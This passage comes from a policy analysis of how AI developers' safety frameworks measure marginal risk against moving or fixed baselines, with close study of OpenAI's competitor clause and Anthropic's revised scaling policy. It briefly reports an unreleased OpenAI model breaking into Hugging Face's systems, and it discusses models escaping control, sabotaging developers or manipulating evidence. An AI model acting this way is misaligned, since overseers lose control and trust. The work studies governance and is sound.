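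Koessler and colleagues point out that someone also has to decide whether the baseline includes the company's own existing models or only its competitors'. It is also unclear whether to include models that competitors are expected to release soon. If every company counts them, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

They also distinguish dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, from dangers that AI creates, such as a model escaping human control. Marginal risk suits the first kind better. No model could escape before AI existed, so the risk of escape added to a pre-AI world is the whole risk. They want companies to state any increase in percentage points or numbers of deaths, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

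### Which baselines companies state

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, sort baselines by whether they include modern AI. A pre-AI baseline is a world without it, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes whichever available models already enable the most harm. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found them inconsistent about which baseline they were using. In the made-up example, the added risk is 6 points over the pre-AI baseline but 1 point over the post-AI baseline, so a reader who doesn't know the baseline can't tell what "low marginal risk" means.

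The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include most of the large American developers, described the range of baselines in use in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025). At that time, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's dangers, before considering safeguards. Microsoft compared its models with currently available tools, including open-weight models. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes, which people couldn't achieve with existing resources, including other companies' frontier models. Amazon asked whether a model gave significant help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools".

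Amazon's framework is ambiguous about whether its baseline includes other AI models. It gives internet search as an example of an existing tool, which suggests a pre-AI baseline. But a competitor's chatbot is also an existing tool, and Williams and colleagues think that Amazon's comparison might include other models. If it does, the standard becomes more permissive every year as competitors' models improve, even if the wording stays the same.

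The Forum calls the two approaches "static historical standards" and "marginal risk assessments". It uses "marginal" more narrowly than GovAI, whose use of the term also covers a comparison with 2023, since that too measures a difference from a baseline.

### How small additions accumulate

The main objection to a moving baseline is that it limits the size of each step but not the number of steps. Suppose that without modern AI there would be a 1% chance of some catastrophe over the next ten years. A rule allows any release that adds no more than 1 percentage point to the risk from the best models already available. Developers then release ten models, one after another, and each is capable enough to add exactly 1 point. Compare this with a rule that allows no more than 2 points above the original 1%:

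| Release | Total risk afterwards | Added over the best model available | Moving limit of 1 point | Added over the fixed baseline | Fixed limit of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2% | 1 point | Passes | 1 point | Passes |
| 2nd | 3% | 1 point | Passes | 2 points | Passes |
| 3rd | 4% | 1 point | Passes | 3 points | Fails |
| 10th | 11% | 1 point | Passes | 10 points | Fails |

Under the moving limit, every release passes and the risk rises from 1% to 11%. Under the fixed limit, the third release fails, so the risk stops at 3% if developers obey the rule. A stricter moving limit would only slow the rise. If it allowed 0.1 percentage points per release, a hundred releases would add the same 10 points.

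A developer could also get a large increase in risk past the moving limit by splitting it across several releases. A model that adds 5 points at once would fail, but if the company released four intermediate models first, all five would pass. This could happen without any dishonesty, since companies often release improved models in small steps for ordinary commercial reasons. And if five companies each make two of the ten releases, each can correctly say it has added only 2 points.

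Alaga and Chen warn of this outcome, in which every model looks safe by itself while the cumulative danger becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls it "risk creep" and adds that an irresponsible company can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a much more dangerous model. In the example, if a reckless developer released a model that took the risk straight to 11%, nine other developers could then release models just as dangerous. Each would add no risk relative to the moving baseline, at least if attackers need only one model.

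The fixed limit is also awkward, because early developers can use it up. The third developer adds only 1 point, as each of the first two did, but its model fails because of what they released before it. This may be unfair, but the limit does protect the public, whose risk depends on the total.

### What a trial in a laboratory can measure

All these calculations require a way to measure the added risk. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing an AI system directly with the process it would replace, because the results that would show how often either one makes mistakes may take years to appear or cost too much to check.

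For biological weapons, researchers can compare people who have AI with people who don't. Hong and colleagues (2026) describe their study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, as the largest public randomised trial of this kind. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to a group that could use AI chatbots or a group that had only the internet. Participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Independent judges assessed the results, and the researchers registered their analysis plan before learning who had been in which group. Most earlier trials of practical laboratory work were short or had ten or fewer participants.

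Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The chatbots' poor result is surprising, given how well such models do on written biology tests. In Anthropic's planning trial, by contrast, people with its models scored much higher than those with only the internet. Chatbots may help much more with planning than with laboratory work, but the two trials also used different people and tasks, so we can't attribute the whole contrast to that.

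The result also doesn't show that the chatbots were useless, because the trial was too small. If the groups were about equal in size, the percentages correspond to roughly four successes in one group and five in the other. By a rough calculation, the difference has a 95% margin of error of 7 or 8 percentage points either way, so the data are compatible with AI nearly doubling the success rate or considerably lowering it. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, around four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%.

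The internet-only group is close to a pre-AI baseline, so the trial estimates what AI adds to a world without it. To measure what one company's model adds to its rivals' models, researchers would need to compare a group using only the rivals' models with a group using those and the company's own. They would also need many more people, because success rates probably differ less between two good chatbots than between either one and web search. If 6.6% succeeded with the rivals' models and 8.6% succeeded when the company's model was added, the trial would need roughly 2,750 people per group to have the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. Companies are unlikely to run a virology laboratory trial with 5,500 novices before each release.

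A trial that compares a chatbot with the internet alone can still provide evidence about what the chatbot adds to its rivals. If it gives novices no help beyond what they can find online, it also gives no help to novices who have the internet and a rival's chatbot, unless the two chatbots are useful only in combination. So strong evidence of no effect against a pre-AI baseline would be good evidence of no effect against a post-AI one. Hong and colleagues don't have such strong evidence, because their margin of error is too wide. Evidence that a model adds nothing to its rivals doesn't show that it adds nothing to the internet, since the model may be harmless or the rivals may be equally dangerous.

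A success rate in a laboratory is only one part of a risk. The risk also depends on how many people will try to build a weapon, whether somebody will stop them, and how many people the weapon would kill. The success rate was also measured in novices, and AI could help a trained biologist in quite different ways.

### What a developer can't see of its rivals

Instead of running trials, a company can buy access to a competitor's chatbot and give it the same written tests as its own. This is quick and cheap, but the company will usually test its own model without safeguards and the competitor's with them. If the competitor's chatbot gives no answer, the model may lack the knowledge or a filter may have blocked the response. Open-weight models are easier to test because anyone can remove their safeguards, so comparisons with them are likely to be more reliable.

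The alternative is to rely on what competitors publish about their models. As Williams and colleagues note, these results may be incomplete, come from tests that aren't comparable, or exaggerate what the model can do. If a company believes an exaggerated claim, it will set the baseline too high and conclude that its own model adds less risk than it does. Companies find it hard to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it said it hadn't yet determined whether the model had definitely reached the level that required them.

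Competitors' safeguards are even harder to assess. Companies keep some of them secret for commercial or security reasons, and testing a chatbot from outside doesn't reveal everything. For example, a tester who gets one dangerous answer doesn't know whether the company has detected it and is about to close the account. Two companies may also use quite different methods that work equally well. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have rigorous ways to evaluate even their own safeguards, and they suspect that commercial pressure could lead a company to overrate its own and underrate its rivals'. There have been exceptions to the secrecy, such as in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

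Competitors also have models they haven't released. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies make decisions about internal use than about public releases. How much these models matter to the baseline depends on the danger. A terrorist can't use a private model unless somebody steals it, so it is reasonable to leave it out of the baseline for misuse, though that baseline will be out of date once the competitor releases the model. But an unreleased model can still sabotage its developer or escape. For those dangers, unreleased models may be the most important part of the post-AI baseline, and nobody outside the competitor can see them.

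### How fast a moving baseline shifts

Open-weight models give a rough indication of when the baseline moves, because once a capability is available in an open model, no company can use a filter to block access to it. In 2024, NTIA advised the government to assess how long capabilities in leading closed models take to appear in open ones, according to the Benton Institute's summary, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

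Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. It measured the gap on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months and about 7 points.

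The lag differs between skills. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The best open model on the cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. If open models do relatively better on public tests than on private ones, the true lags are longer.

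So when a closed model gains a dangerous new capability, open models may match it in just four to seven months. After that, a developer using open models as its baseline can stop counting the capability as added risk. If every such shift allowed another point of risk, as in the example, reaching the ten points would take a little over three years at four months per shift and about five and a half years at six or seven. This is only an illustration, because an index of general ability can't be converted into a chance of catastrophe. But it suggests that a company reviewing its safety framework once a year could find that the baseline had moved two or three times since the last review.

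Trials take long enough that the baseline can move before the results are published. Hong and colleagues studied models from mid-2025 and published in February 2026. If downloadable models lag behind the best ones in biology by about as much as they do in other areas, anyone could by then download a model about as good as those in the trial. The finding still helps to show what AI had added by 2025 beyond what the internet offered, but by the time it was published, the models tested no longer represented the latest ones well and were becoming part of the post-AI baseline.

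### The case for letting the baseline move

Despite the drift, there is a serious argument for comparing a model with the world as it is. Suppose the reckless developer in the example has already released a model that raised the risk to 11%, and a careful company has a model half as dangerous. The careful company's model adds 5 points to the fixed baseline, so it fails. But if attackers can easily use the worse model, keeping the safer one off the market prevents almost no harm, and the public loses any benefits it would have brought. The Frontier Model Forum warns that fixed standards could put a developer at a disadvantage when others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that companies may be unable to sustain them without common standards across the industry. The Forum's members would face that disadvantage, so they can be expected to favor the argument, but their interest in it doesn't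 make it wrong.

The Forum also objects that the world changes for reasons unrelated to AI. If every company that sells DNA started checking its orders properly, a model that would have been dangerous in 2023 might become much less so. A new and cheap laboratory technique could have the opposite effect. A strict comparison with 2023 would miss both changes. Kapoor and colleagues asked analysts to anticipate new defences for much the same reason. The comparison also becomes harder to carry out over time, because a realistic control group needs people who do research as people did before chatbots.

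Even a limit on the size of each step has some value, because ten increases of 1 point, spread over several years, give governments and researchers more chance to notice the danger and respond than one increase of 10 points would. But this helps only if somebody tracks the total, and Ziosi and colleagues worry that shifting baselines will create a false sense of safety.

These arguments support using a moving baseline to decide what one company should do, given how everyone else behaves, but not to decide whether the overall danger is acceptable. A fixed baseline is much better for that. A developer could report both figures with little extra work, since it has to test the new model either way. In the example, the tenth developer would report that its model adds 1 point to what is already available, and that AI has added 10 points in total.

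The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards at least as strict as the industry's current level, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to know what that level is. Sharing this information would help with the secrecy problem. But risk can still rise even if every developer matches the current level, because the same safeguards will leave more risk as models become more capable.

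Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, be more open about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The last is the most difficult, because a fixed baseline can show that the world has passed the limit but doesn't give any developer the power to bring the risk back down. If the excess comes from a competitor's closed model, the competitor can still withdraw it or add filters, but nobody can withdraw open weights. The only way to reduce the risk from those is to improve defences against people who already have the model.

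## Company rules that relax safeguards when competitors have weaker ones

Some companies have written a moving baseline into their rules. OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, made no allowance for competitors. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has a short section called "Marginal risk", which lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer has an equally dangerous model and protects it less well. The reasoning is the same as in the three-chatbot example, where a filter does little good if attackers can get the same answers elsewhere.

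### OpenAI's clause, step by step

The clause is an exception to OpenAI's ordinary rule. The company tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model reaches High in biology, for example, if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools they had in 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches Critical if it poses a qualitatively new danger, such as being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models even during development.

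To lower the safeguards it requires, OpenAI has to go through these steps:

1. Another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability in one of the three areas, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's.
2. OpenAI is able to "rigorously confirm" that this has happened.
3. OpenAI assesses that lowering its own safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
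4. OpenAI publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
5. OpenAI keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this claim.

The adjustment applies only to the capability area in question, so a rival's careless biology model would not justify weaker protection against cyberattacks.

The clause doesn't specify who decides whether to use it, so OpenAI would presumably follow its usual process. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Nobody outside the company has to agree. Employees may ask for a summary of the recommendation, within limits for sensitive information, so a decision to use the clause would probably become known inside OpenAI.

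The clause sets no fixed minimum for the safeguards. If the rival has none, even a weak filter is more protective, and only the third step would stop OpenAI from weakening its safeguards that much. The clause also sets no deadline for the public acknowledgement and doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves. For Critical models, which the clause also covers, OpenAI's ordinary rule is to halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards. The clause leaves open whether OpenAI could relax that rule too.

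Fortune (2025) reported that one criticism of the new framework focused on the sentence in which OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements. OpenAI's announcement gives the conditions for doing so in the next sentence but leaves out the promise to share evidence. The announcement also mentions only rivals that release a system, whereas the framework includes rivals that develop one without releasing it. This last difference shouldn't matter much for misuse. Attackers can't use a rival's unreleased model unless they steal it, so OpenAI would struggle to show that dropping its own filters adds no risk.

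One strength of the clause is that it doesn't change the capability thresholds. OpenAI measures High capability in biology against the tools available in 2021, so a model stays High whatever competitors release. However, the baseline OpenAI uses to decide how well to protect the model does change with what competitors do.

However, another part of the framework could lead to the same result with fewer conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments". It reviews competitors' models that have crossed the thresholds, along with "any public evidence" of their safeguards, which is a much lower standard of proof than rigorous confirmation. The group could conclude that a fairly weak filter is sufficient because rivals already offer the same help. OpenAI would then have no adjustment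 to acknowledge, since it would not have lowered any requirement. Outsiders might still find out, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, though it reserves the right to redact or summarise it.

### The unfinished rewrite

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. As background, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* says more mildly that OpenAI is "looking to evolve" the framework. OpenAI announced safety measures for monitoring, alignment and security at the same time, but it is unclear whether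 the competitor clause will survive.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have replaced its April 2025 framework, so the clause in it still seems to be in force. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model and still linked to that framework. OpenAI's safety news page lists no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has no clause that relaxes safeguards when competitors are reckless. It explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, and it covers smaller disasters than the older framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk is above the acceptable level until additional safeguards have brought the risk down.

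OpenAI (2026) says the 2025 framework "remains the foundation" for its approach to the most serious risks, but the two frameworks could conflict. The 2025 framework might allow OpenAI to lower a safeguard because of a rival's behaviour, while the 2026 framework would still forbid the release if the remaining risk were too high. For the models it covers, the 2026 framework ought therefore to limit OpenAI's use of the clause about competitors. But OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, and its assessments may draw on "market analyses" and on what it learns from other deployed models, so competitors could still influence its decisions.

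### What other companies' rules allow

The GovAI brief by Williams and colleagues identifies five companies besides OpenAI whose frameworks refer, at least implicitly, to competitors' models. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a provision much like OpenAI's. The rules at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon differ a good deal from OpenAI's and from each other.

Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, didn't mention competitors. According to Williams and colleagues, the second version warned that the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The third version, in September 2025, removed that line but still lets the company adjust the recommended level of security for a model whose capabilities don't differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This clause is narrower than OpenAI's because it covers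 security rather than every kind of safeguard, but the passages reviewed here don't include a promise to announce the change or to keep protections stronger than the competitor's.

Google DeepMind also writes that adopting certain protections would reduce risk for society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". This claim is correct if every attacker can switch to another company's model. If 80% switch, as in the earlier example with five companies, the claim is slightly exaggerated, because the first four filters still reduce risk a little. The claim also gives a company at least as much reason to persuade others to improve their protection as to relax its own.

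Meta makes the comparison earlier, when it decides whether a model is dangerous. A model meets Meta's critical threshold only if a specified catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither is critical, because attackers without one could use the other. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

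Meta's rule is more permissive than OpenAI's clause in one respect. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards, the public would know that the company considered its model dangerous and had chosen to protect it less. Under Meta's rule, the same model might never count as critical, so Meta would have no safeguard to lower and nothing to announce. Williams and colleagues add that Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when it releases models below the critical threshold, which may lead it to choose lighter protection. Meta's release of such a model could then allow another company to use a competitor clause.

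Microsoft and Amazon also build the comparison into their assessment of the model, though Amazon may not have had other companies' models in mind.

| Framework | What a competitor's model can change | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | The safeguards OpenAI requires in one capability area | Rigorous confirmation, no meaningful rise in overall risk, public acknowledgement, safeguards stronger than the competitor's |
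| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | Nothing explicitly | No deployment while residual risk is above the acceptable level |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The recommended level of security | The other model is publicly available, about as capable and less secure |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model counts as critical | The catastrophe could happen without Meta's model |
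| Microsoft, February 2025 | The level of dangerous capability Microsoft assigns | The comparison is one part of a wider assessment |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Possibly whether a model crosses a threshold | The comparison is with public research and "existing tools", which might include other models |

The other seven developers with frameworks at the time of the brief were xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver, G42 and Shanghai AI Lab. Williams and colleagues don't attribute a competitor comparison to any of them, but they claim only to have found "at least six", so this is weak evidence that these seven have no such rule. Companies revise these documents often (Google DeepMind published three versions in sixteen months), so some of the rules in the table may have changed since October 2025.

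### Whether OpenAI could confirm the facts

Williams and colleagues accept the intuition behind competitor clauses, but they find explicit justifications only from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI says a reckless rival would limit what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve, and Anthropic said its contribution to the risk would be small. Williams and colleagues also point to a motive that none of the frameworks mentions. Safeguards take time and money, and companies may fear falling behind competitors that don't invest in them.

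They doubt that a company can see enough of its rivals' models and safeguards to establish the necessary facts, and the frameworks don't explain how companies would do so. "Weaker" may not have a clear meaning either, because OpenAI's own framework accepts several kinds of protection against misuse, including training a model to refuse, monitoring its users, and giving access only to people OpenAI trusts. A rival's model that answers every question might look unprotected even though only a few vetted laboratories can use it.

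OpenAI could reply that its wording lets it use the clause only if it can rigorously confirm the facts, so the clause becomes harder to use when competitors are secretive. That is a good answer to the objection that the clause rests on guesswork, but a weaker one to the worry about bias, because OpenAI would be judging its own rigour when it had a commercial reason to find the evidence convincing.

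At the moment, OpenAI apparently couldn't meet its own standard for most competitors. In late November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, complained in *People must remain in control of the future* that the company increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". OpenAI can hardly have confirmed that a competitor's standards aren't comparable if it doesn't know whether they are.

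Open-weight models are the main exception, because OpenAI can download one and test it without its safeguards. OpenAI is probably most likely to use the clause when an open model crosses the High threshold, since the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. The case for relaxing safeguards would also be strongest then, because nobody can recall the weights.

Closed models may become easier to check. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Their findings could help OpenAI show that its safeguards remain stronger than a rival's, but they can't show how strong the rival's are unless the rival lets assessors in too. If every company did, the objection about verification would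 be much weaker, but companies would also find it much easier to meet the conditions for relaxing their safeguards.

### Whether the overall risk would stay the same

Even a company with perfect information would have to decide what counts as a "meaningful" increase in risk. OpenAI doesn't define the word, and Williams and colleagues argue that the answer depends on the kind of danger.

In the five-company example for misuse, 80% of blocked attackers can switch to another company. If four companies have perfect filters and the fifth has none, the chance of a catastrophe is 8.4%. If OpenAI, one of the four, drops its filter, the risk rises to 8.8%. (OpenAI would have to keep slightly more protection than the fifth company, but the difference could be very small.) An increase of 0.4 points might well pass as not meaningful, and if all attackers could switch, there would be no increase. But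 if all four companies reason this way, the risk reaches 10%, and the clause doesn't require OpenAI to count the increases that others have made or will make.

Relaxing safeguards can also make a competitor's later improvement almost useless, a larger harm that the third condition doesn't cover. Suppose the reckless company later installs a perfect filter, perhaps because a government forces it to. If the other four companies have kept their filters, the risk falls from 8.4% to zero. If they have all relaxed them, it falls only from 10% to 9.6%. Relaxing therefore adds 1.6 percentage points of risk before the reckless company installs its filter and 9.6 points afterward. Requiring companies to restore their safeguards as soon as the competitor improves would mostly solve this problem, if they could do so quickly. The problem is smaller when the competitor's model is open-weight, because it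 can't be repaired.

Lowering safeguards against loss of control is much harder to justify. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, and a second such model could double the probability of an escape. Several escaped models might also exchange code and strategies and become harder to contain. A company that applied OpenAI's third condition honestly would probably conclude that it couldn't relax these safeguards at all.

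The word "meaningfully" could still cause trouble here. In the example of the careful developer with a 1% risk of an accident and four rivals at 10% each, the careful developer could let its own risk rise to 5% and still satisfy the requirement to be more protective, since its risk would be half that of any rival. The ecosystem risk would rise from 35.0% to 37.7%. That is a large increase in the chance of a catastrophe, but a company might call it small because it is less than a tenth of the existing risk. The absolute risk, which is the combined risk if all five developers were like the careful one, would rise far more, from 4.9% with each at 1% to 22.6% with each at 5%. OpenAI's clause does not require anyone to calculate the absolute risk, even though it measures how dangerous the lower level of protection would be if every developer adopted it.

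### Whether the clause prevents a race to the bottom

Williams and colleagues worry that a competitor clause lets the least responsible company set the standard for everybody. If one company abandons its safeguards, a second could lower its own to keep up, and others could follow. OpenAI says it requires its safeguards to be more protective than the competitor's in order to avoid such a race.

OpenAI's requirement that its safeguards remain "more protective" than a reckless competitor's only partly prevents a race to the bottom. If every careful company had the same clause and applied it correctly, all of them would keep stronger safeguards than the reckless company. But the clause doesn't specify a margin, so a company with excellent safeguards could give up nearly all of them in response to a rival that has none.

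Mistakes could also start a race even if no company is reckless. Suppose two companies' safeguards both score 90 on a scale from 0 to 100. Each company underestimates the other's score by 10 points and considers a gap of that size a failure to match its own protection. It responds by lowering its safeguards to 1 point above its estimate of the other's, so it still believes it is the more careful of the two. The first company thinks the second is at 80 and drops to 81. The second then thinks the first is at 71 and drops to 72. The first then thinks the second is at 62 and drops to 63.

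OpenAI's promise to share information would help, because accurate evidence about the companies' safeguards would let each company correct its estimate of the other's. The evidence would have to be detailed to be convincing, and some of the details would also help attackers. The brief's other remedy is a regulator, or another body that could intervene or monitor the total risk. That would be more reliable than expecting competitors to correct each other.

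Williams and colleagues suggest that relaxing safeguards could also hurt the company that does it, by damaging public trust and increasing legal liability. A company that has identified a danger, protected against it and then weakened the protection would find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. OpenAI's duty to acknowledge the change would make the evidence public. This probably makes OpenAI less likely to use the clause, but it also gives the company a reason to prefer the less visible route, in which the Safety Advisory Group considers rivals' models when deciding which safeguards are sufficient.

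### The companies' best reply, and whether anyone has used a clause

The best defence of a competitor clause is that the alternative, a promise with no exceptions, may be worse. These frameworks are largely voluntary, so a company that had to choose between its safeguards and its business could rewrite the rules, and a promise it would abandon that way offers little protection. A clause with conditions at least commits the company in advance to checking the facts, telling the public and remaining safer than the competitor. Williams and colleagues do not compare the clause with a promise that the company might abandon.

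Safeguards can use a lot of computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. If a safeguard that demanding did almost nothing to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, the company could do more good by using the compute for safety research, although the clause doesn't require it to. But Williams and colleagues note that strong safeguards can bring commercial advantages. A careful company may attract customers and staff, be better prepared for future laws and suffer less damage to its reputation if there is an accident.

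In their November post, Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards, partly so that careful companies would not be at a disadvantage. If every frontier developer followed such standards, there would be little need for competitor clauses. Until then, OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to press for common rules and also to lower its own safeguards if another developer refuses to follow them.

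No company appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. OpenAI has promised to announce it if it uses its formal exception, so the lack of an announcement is some evidence that it hasn't, and weaker evidence that competitors haven't influenced its decisions. For Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, the lack of an announcement means very little, because a comparison inside the risk assessment can keep a model below the threshold without the company invoking a clause.

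OpenAI's most prominent recent decision, however, was to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, at what Altman and Brockman call "a real competitive cost". The pause is evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept a disadvantage, but it doesn't show what the company would do if a competitor released a Critical model with weak safeguards and began to take its customers.

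## Anthropic's separate plans for itself and for the industry, and its risk reports

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in version 3, whereas OpenAI's competitor clause only makes an exception to one. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks all frontier developers would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

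### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and in October 2024 it still described version 2 as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now describes the old promise as one about its models' "absolute" risk. In this report's terms, that is residual risk, because the promise concerned one company's systems with their safeguards in place.

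The old promise was not absolute. Williams and colleagues at GovAI found that the 2025 version had a competitor clause much like OpenAI's, which let Anthropic out of the promise if a rival behaved badly enough. Version 3 no longer makes a general promise, so it doesn't need that exception.

Anthropic's reason is the argument described earlier that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic doesn't promise either to stop or to continue developing a dangerous model if a competitor has already released a comparable one. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the company would not stop in that case, which is more definite than the policy. In April, Anthropic added a statement that it would "strongly consider pausing" even where no commitment requires it.

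### Automated research, in both columns

Anthropic lists its own plans beside its recommendations for the industry in a table with a row for each of four threats. For known chemical and biological weapons, the two columns are nearly the same. Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections, called ASL-3 (the third of its AI Safety Levels), and expects them to meet the industry-wide standard too, though it does not guarantee this.

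The columns are much further apart for automated research. This row applies once Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or once AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Matched roughly by subject, the main entries are:

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends that every developer be able to show |
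|---|---|---|
| Theft and misuse by outsiders | Run ambitious security research projects, and get better at finding jailbreaks than the participants in its public reward programmes | Even users backed by the most capable states would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Malicious insiders | Log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems | Even employees with the most access, including the chief executive, would get no significant help in causing one |
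| Dangerous goals in the models | Assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by studying their internal workings | The models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe, even allowing for evidence they may have manipulated |

Most of Anthropic's plan for itself consists of work it can finish, whereas its recommendations for the industry are results that a developer has to argue it has achieved. Anthropic could therefore complete its whole plan without achieving those results. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the plan's jailbreak goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the reward programmes it had run for its biological weapons filters from April to September. This is progress, but the fact that the system outperformed a few hundred participants doesn't show that the filters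 would withstand attacks by a state.

So for automated research, the company plan sets no limit on residual, marginal or absolute risk. The industry recommendations come closer to an absolute standard, because they describe conduct that Anthropic thinks would be safe if everyone adopted it. But they still depend partly on how others behave. Anthropic would base the level of security on the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime, and developers inside such a regime would not have to guard against theft by each other.

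Anthropic thinks the best way to put the industry-wide recommendations into practice is for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety arguments are good enough, probably under national regulation. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also separated proposals for the industry from the company's own actions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI laws and describes the voluntary steps Anthropic has taken towards them.

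### When Anthropic may rely on marginal risk

Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic can continue because its competitors are dangerous too, but it has to follow special rules. They build on its duty to admit when its models pose significant absolute risk. If it judges that systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal contribution, its risk report must cover four more subjects:

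1. What Anthropic knows about how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors, now and in future.
2. How those comparisons affected its assessment of the risk.
3. What benefits there are, if any, in keeping its models available or developing more capable ones.
4. What it has done to warn the public and to encourage regulation.

The last of these is unusual, and OpenAI's clause contains nothing equivalent. A company that cites the danger from its rivals, while adding to that danger itself, has to explain what it did to address it.

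Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a risk report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with the power to choose some of Anthropic's directors. But if the marginal argument plays a "major role" in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. The four extra analyses are required when the argument plays even a partial role, so Anthropic could have to publish them even when management can still decide alone.

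These rules apply only if Anthropic first concludes that the absolute risk is high. It hasn't set a number for "high". It has so far rated no threat above low, so it has apparently never had to use the rules. In the earlier example of independent accidents, five developers with a 1% risk each would together pose a 4.9% risk of catastrophe. Most people would presumably call that high, but a company that considered only its own 1% could disagree.

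A developer can also make the marginal argument at any level of risk. Even the five developers in the earlier example, each 90% likely to cause a catastrophe, could write the four analyses and truthfully report tiny marginal risks. Only the judgement of the board and the Trust would stop them. The Trust is also weaker than it looks, because the board need only consult it before changing the policy.

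Anthropic doesn't have to get an outside review when it relies on marginal risk. It promises a full outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that matters to the overall assessment. Since April the Trust can request a review in other cases, but as thezvi notes, it didn't request one for the August report.

### Three commitments that depend on competitors

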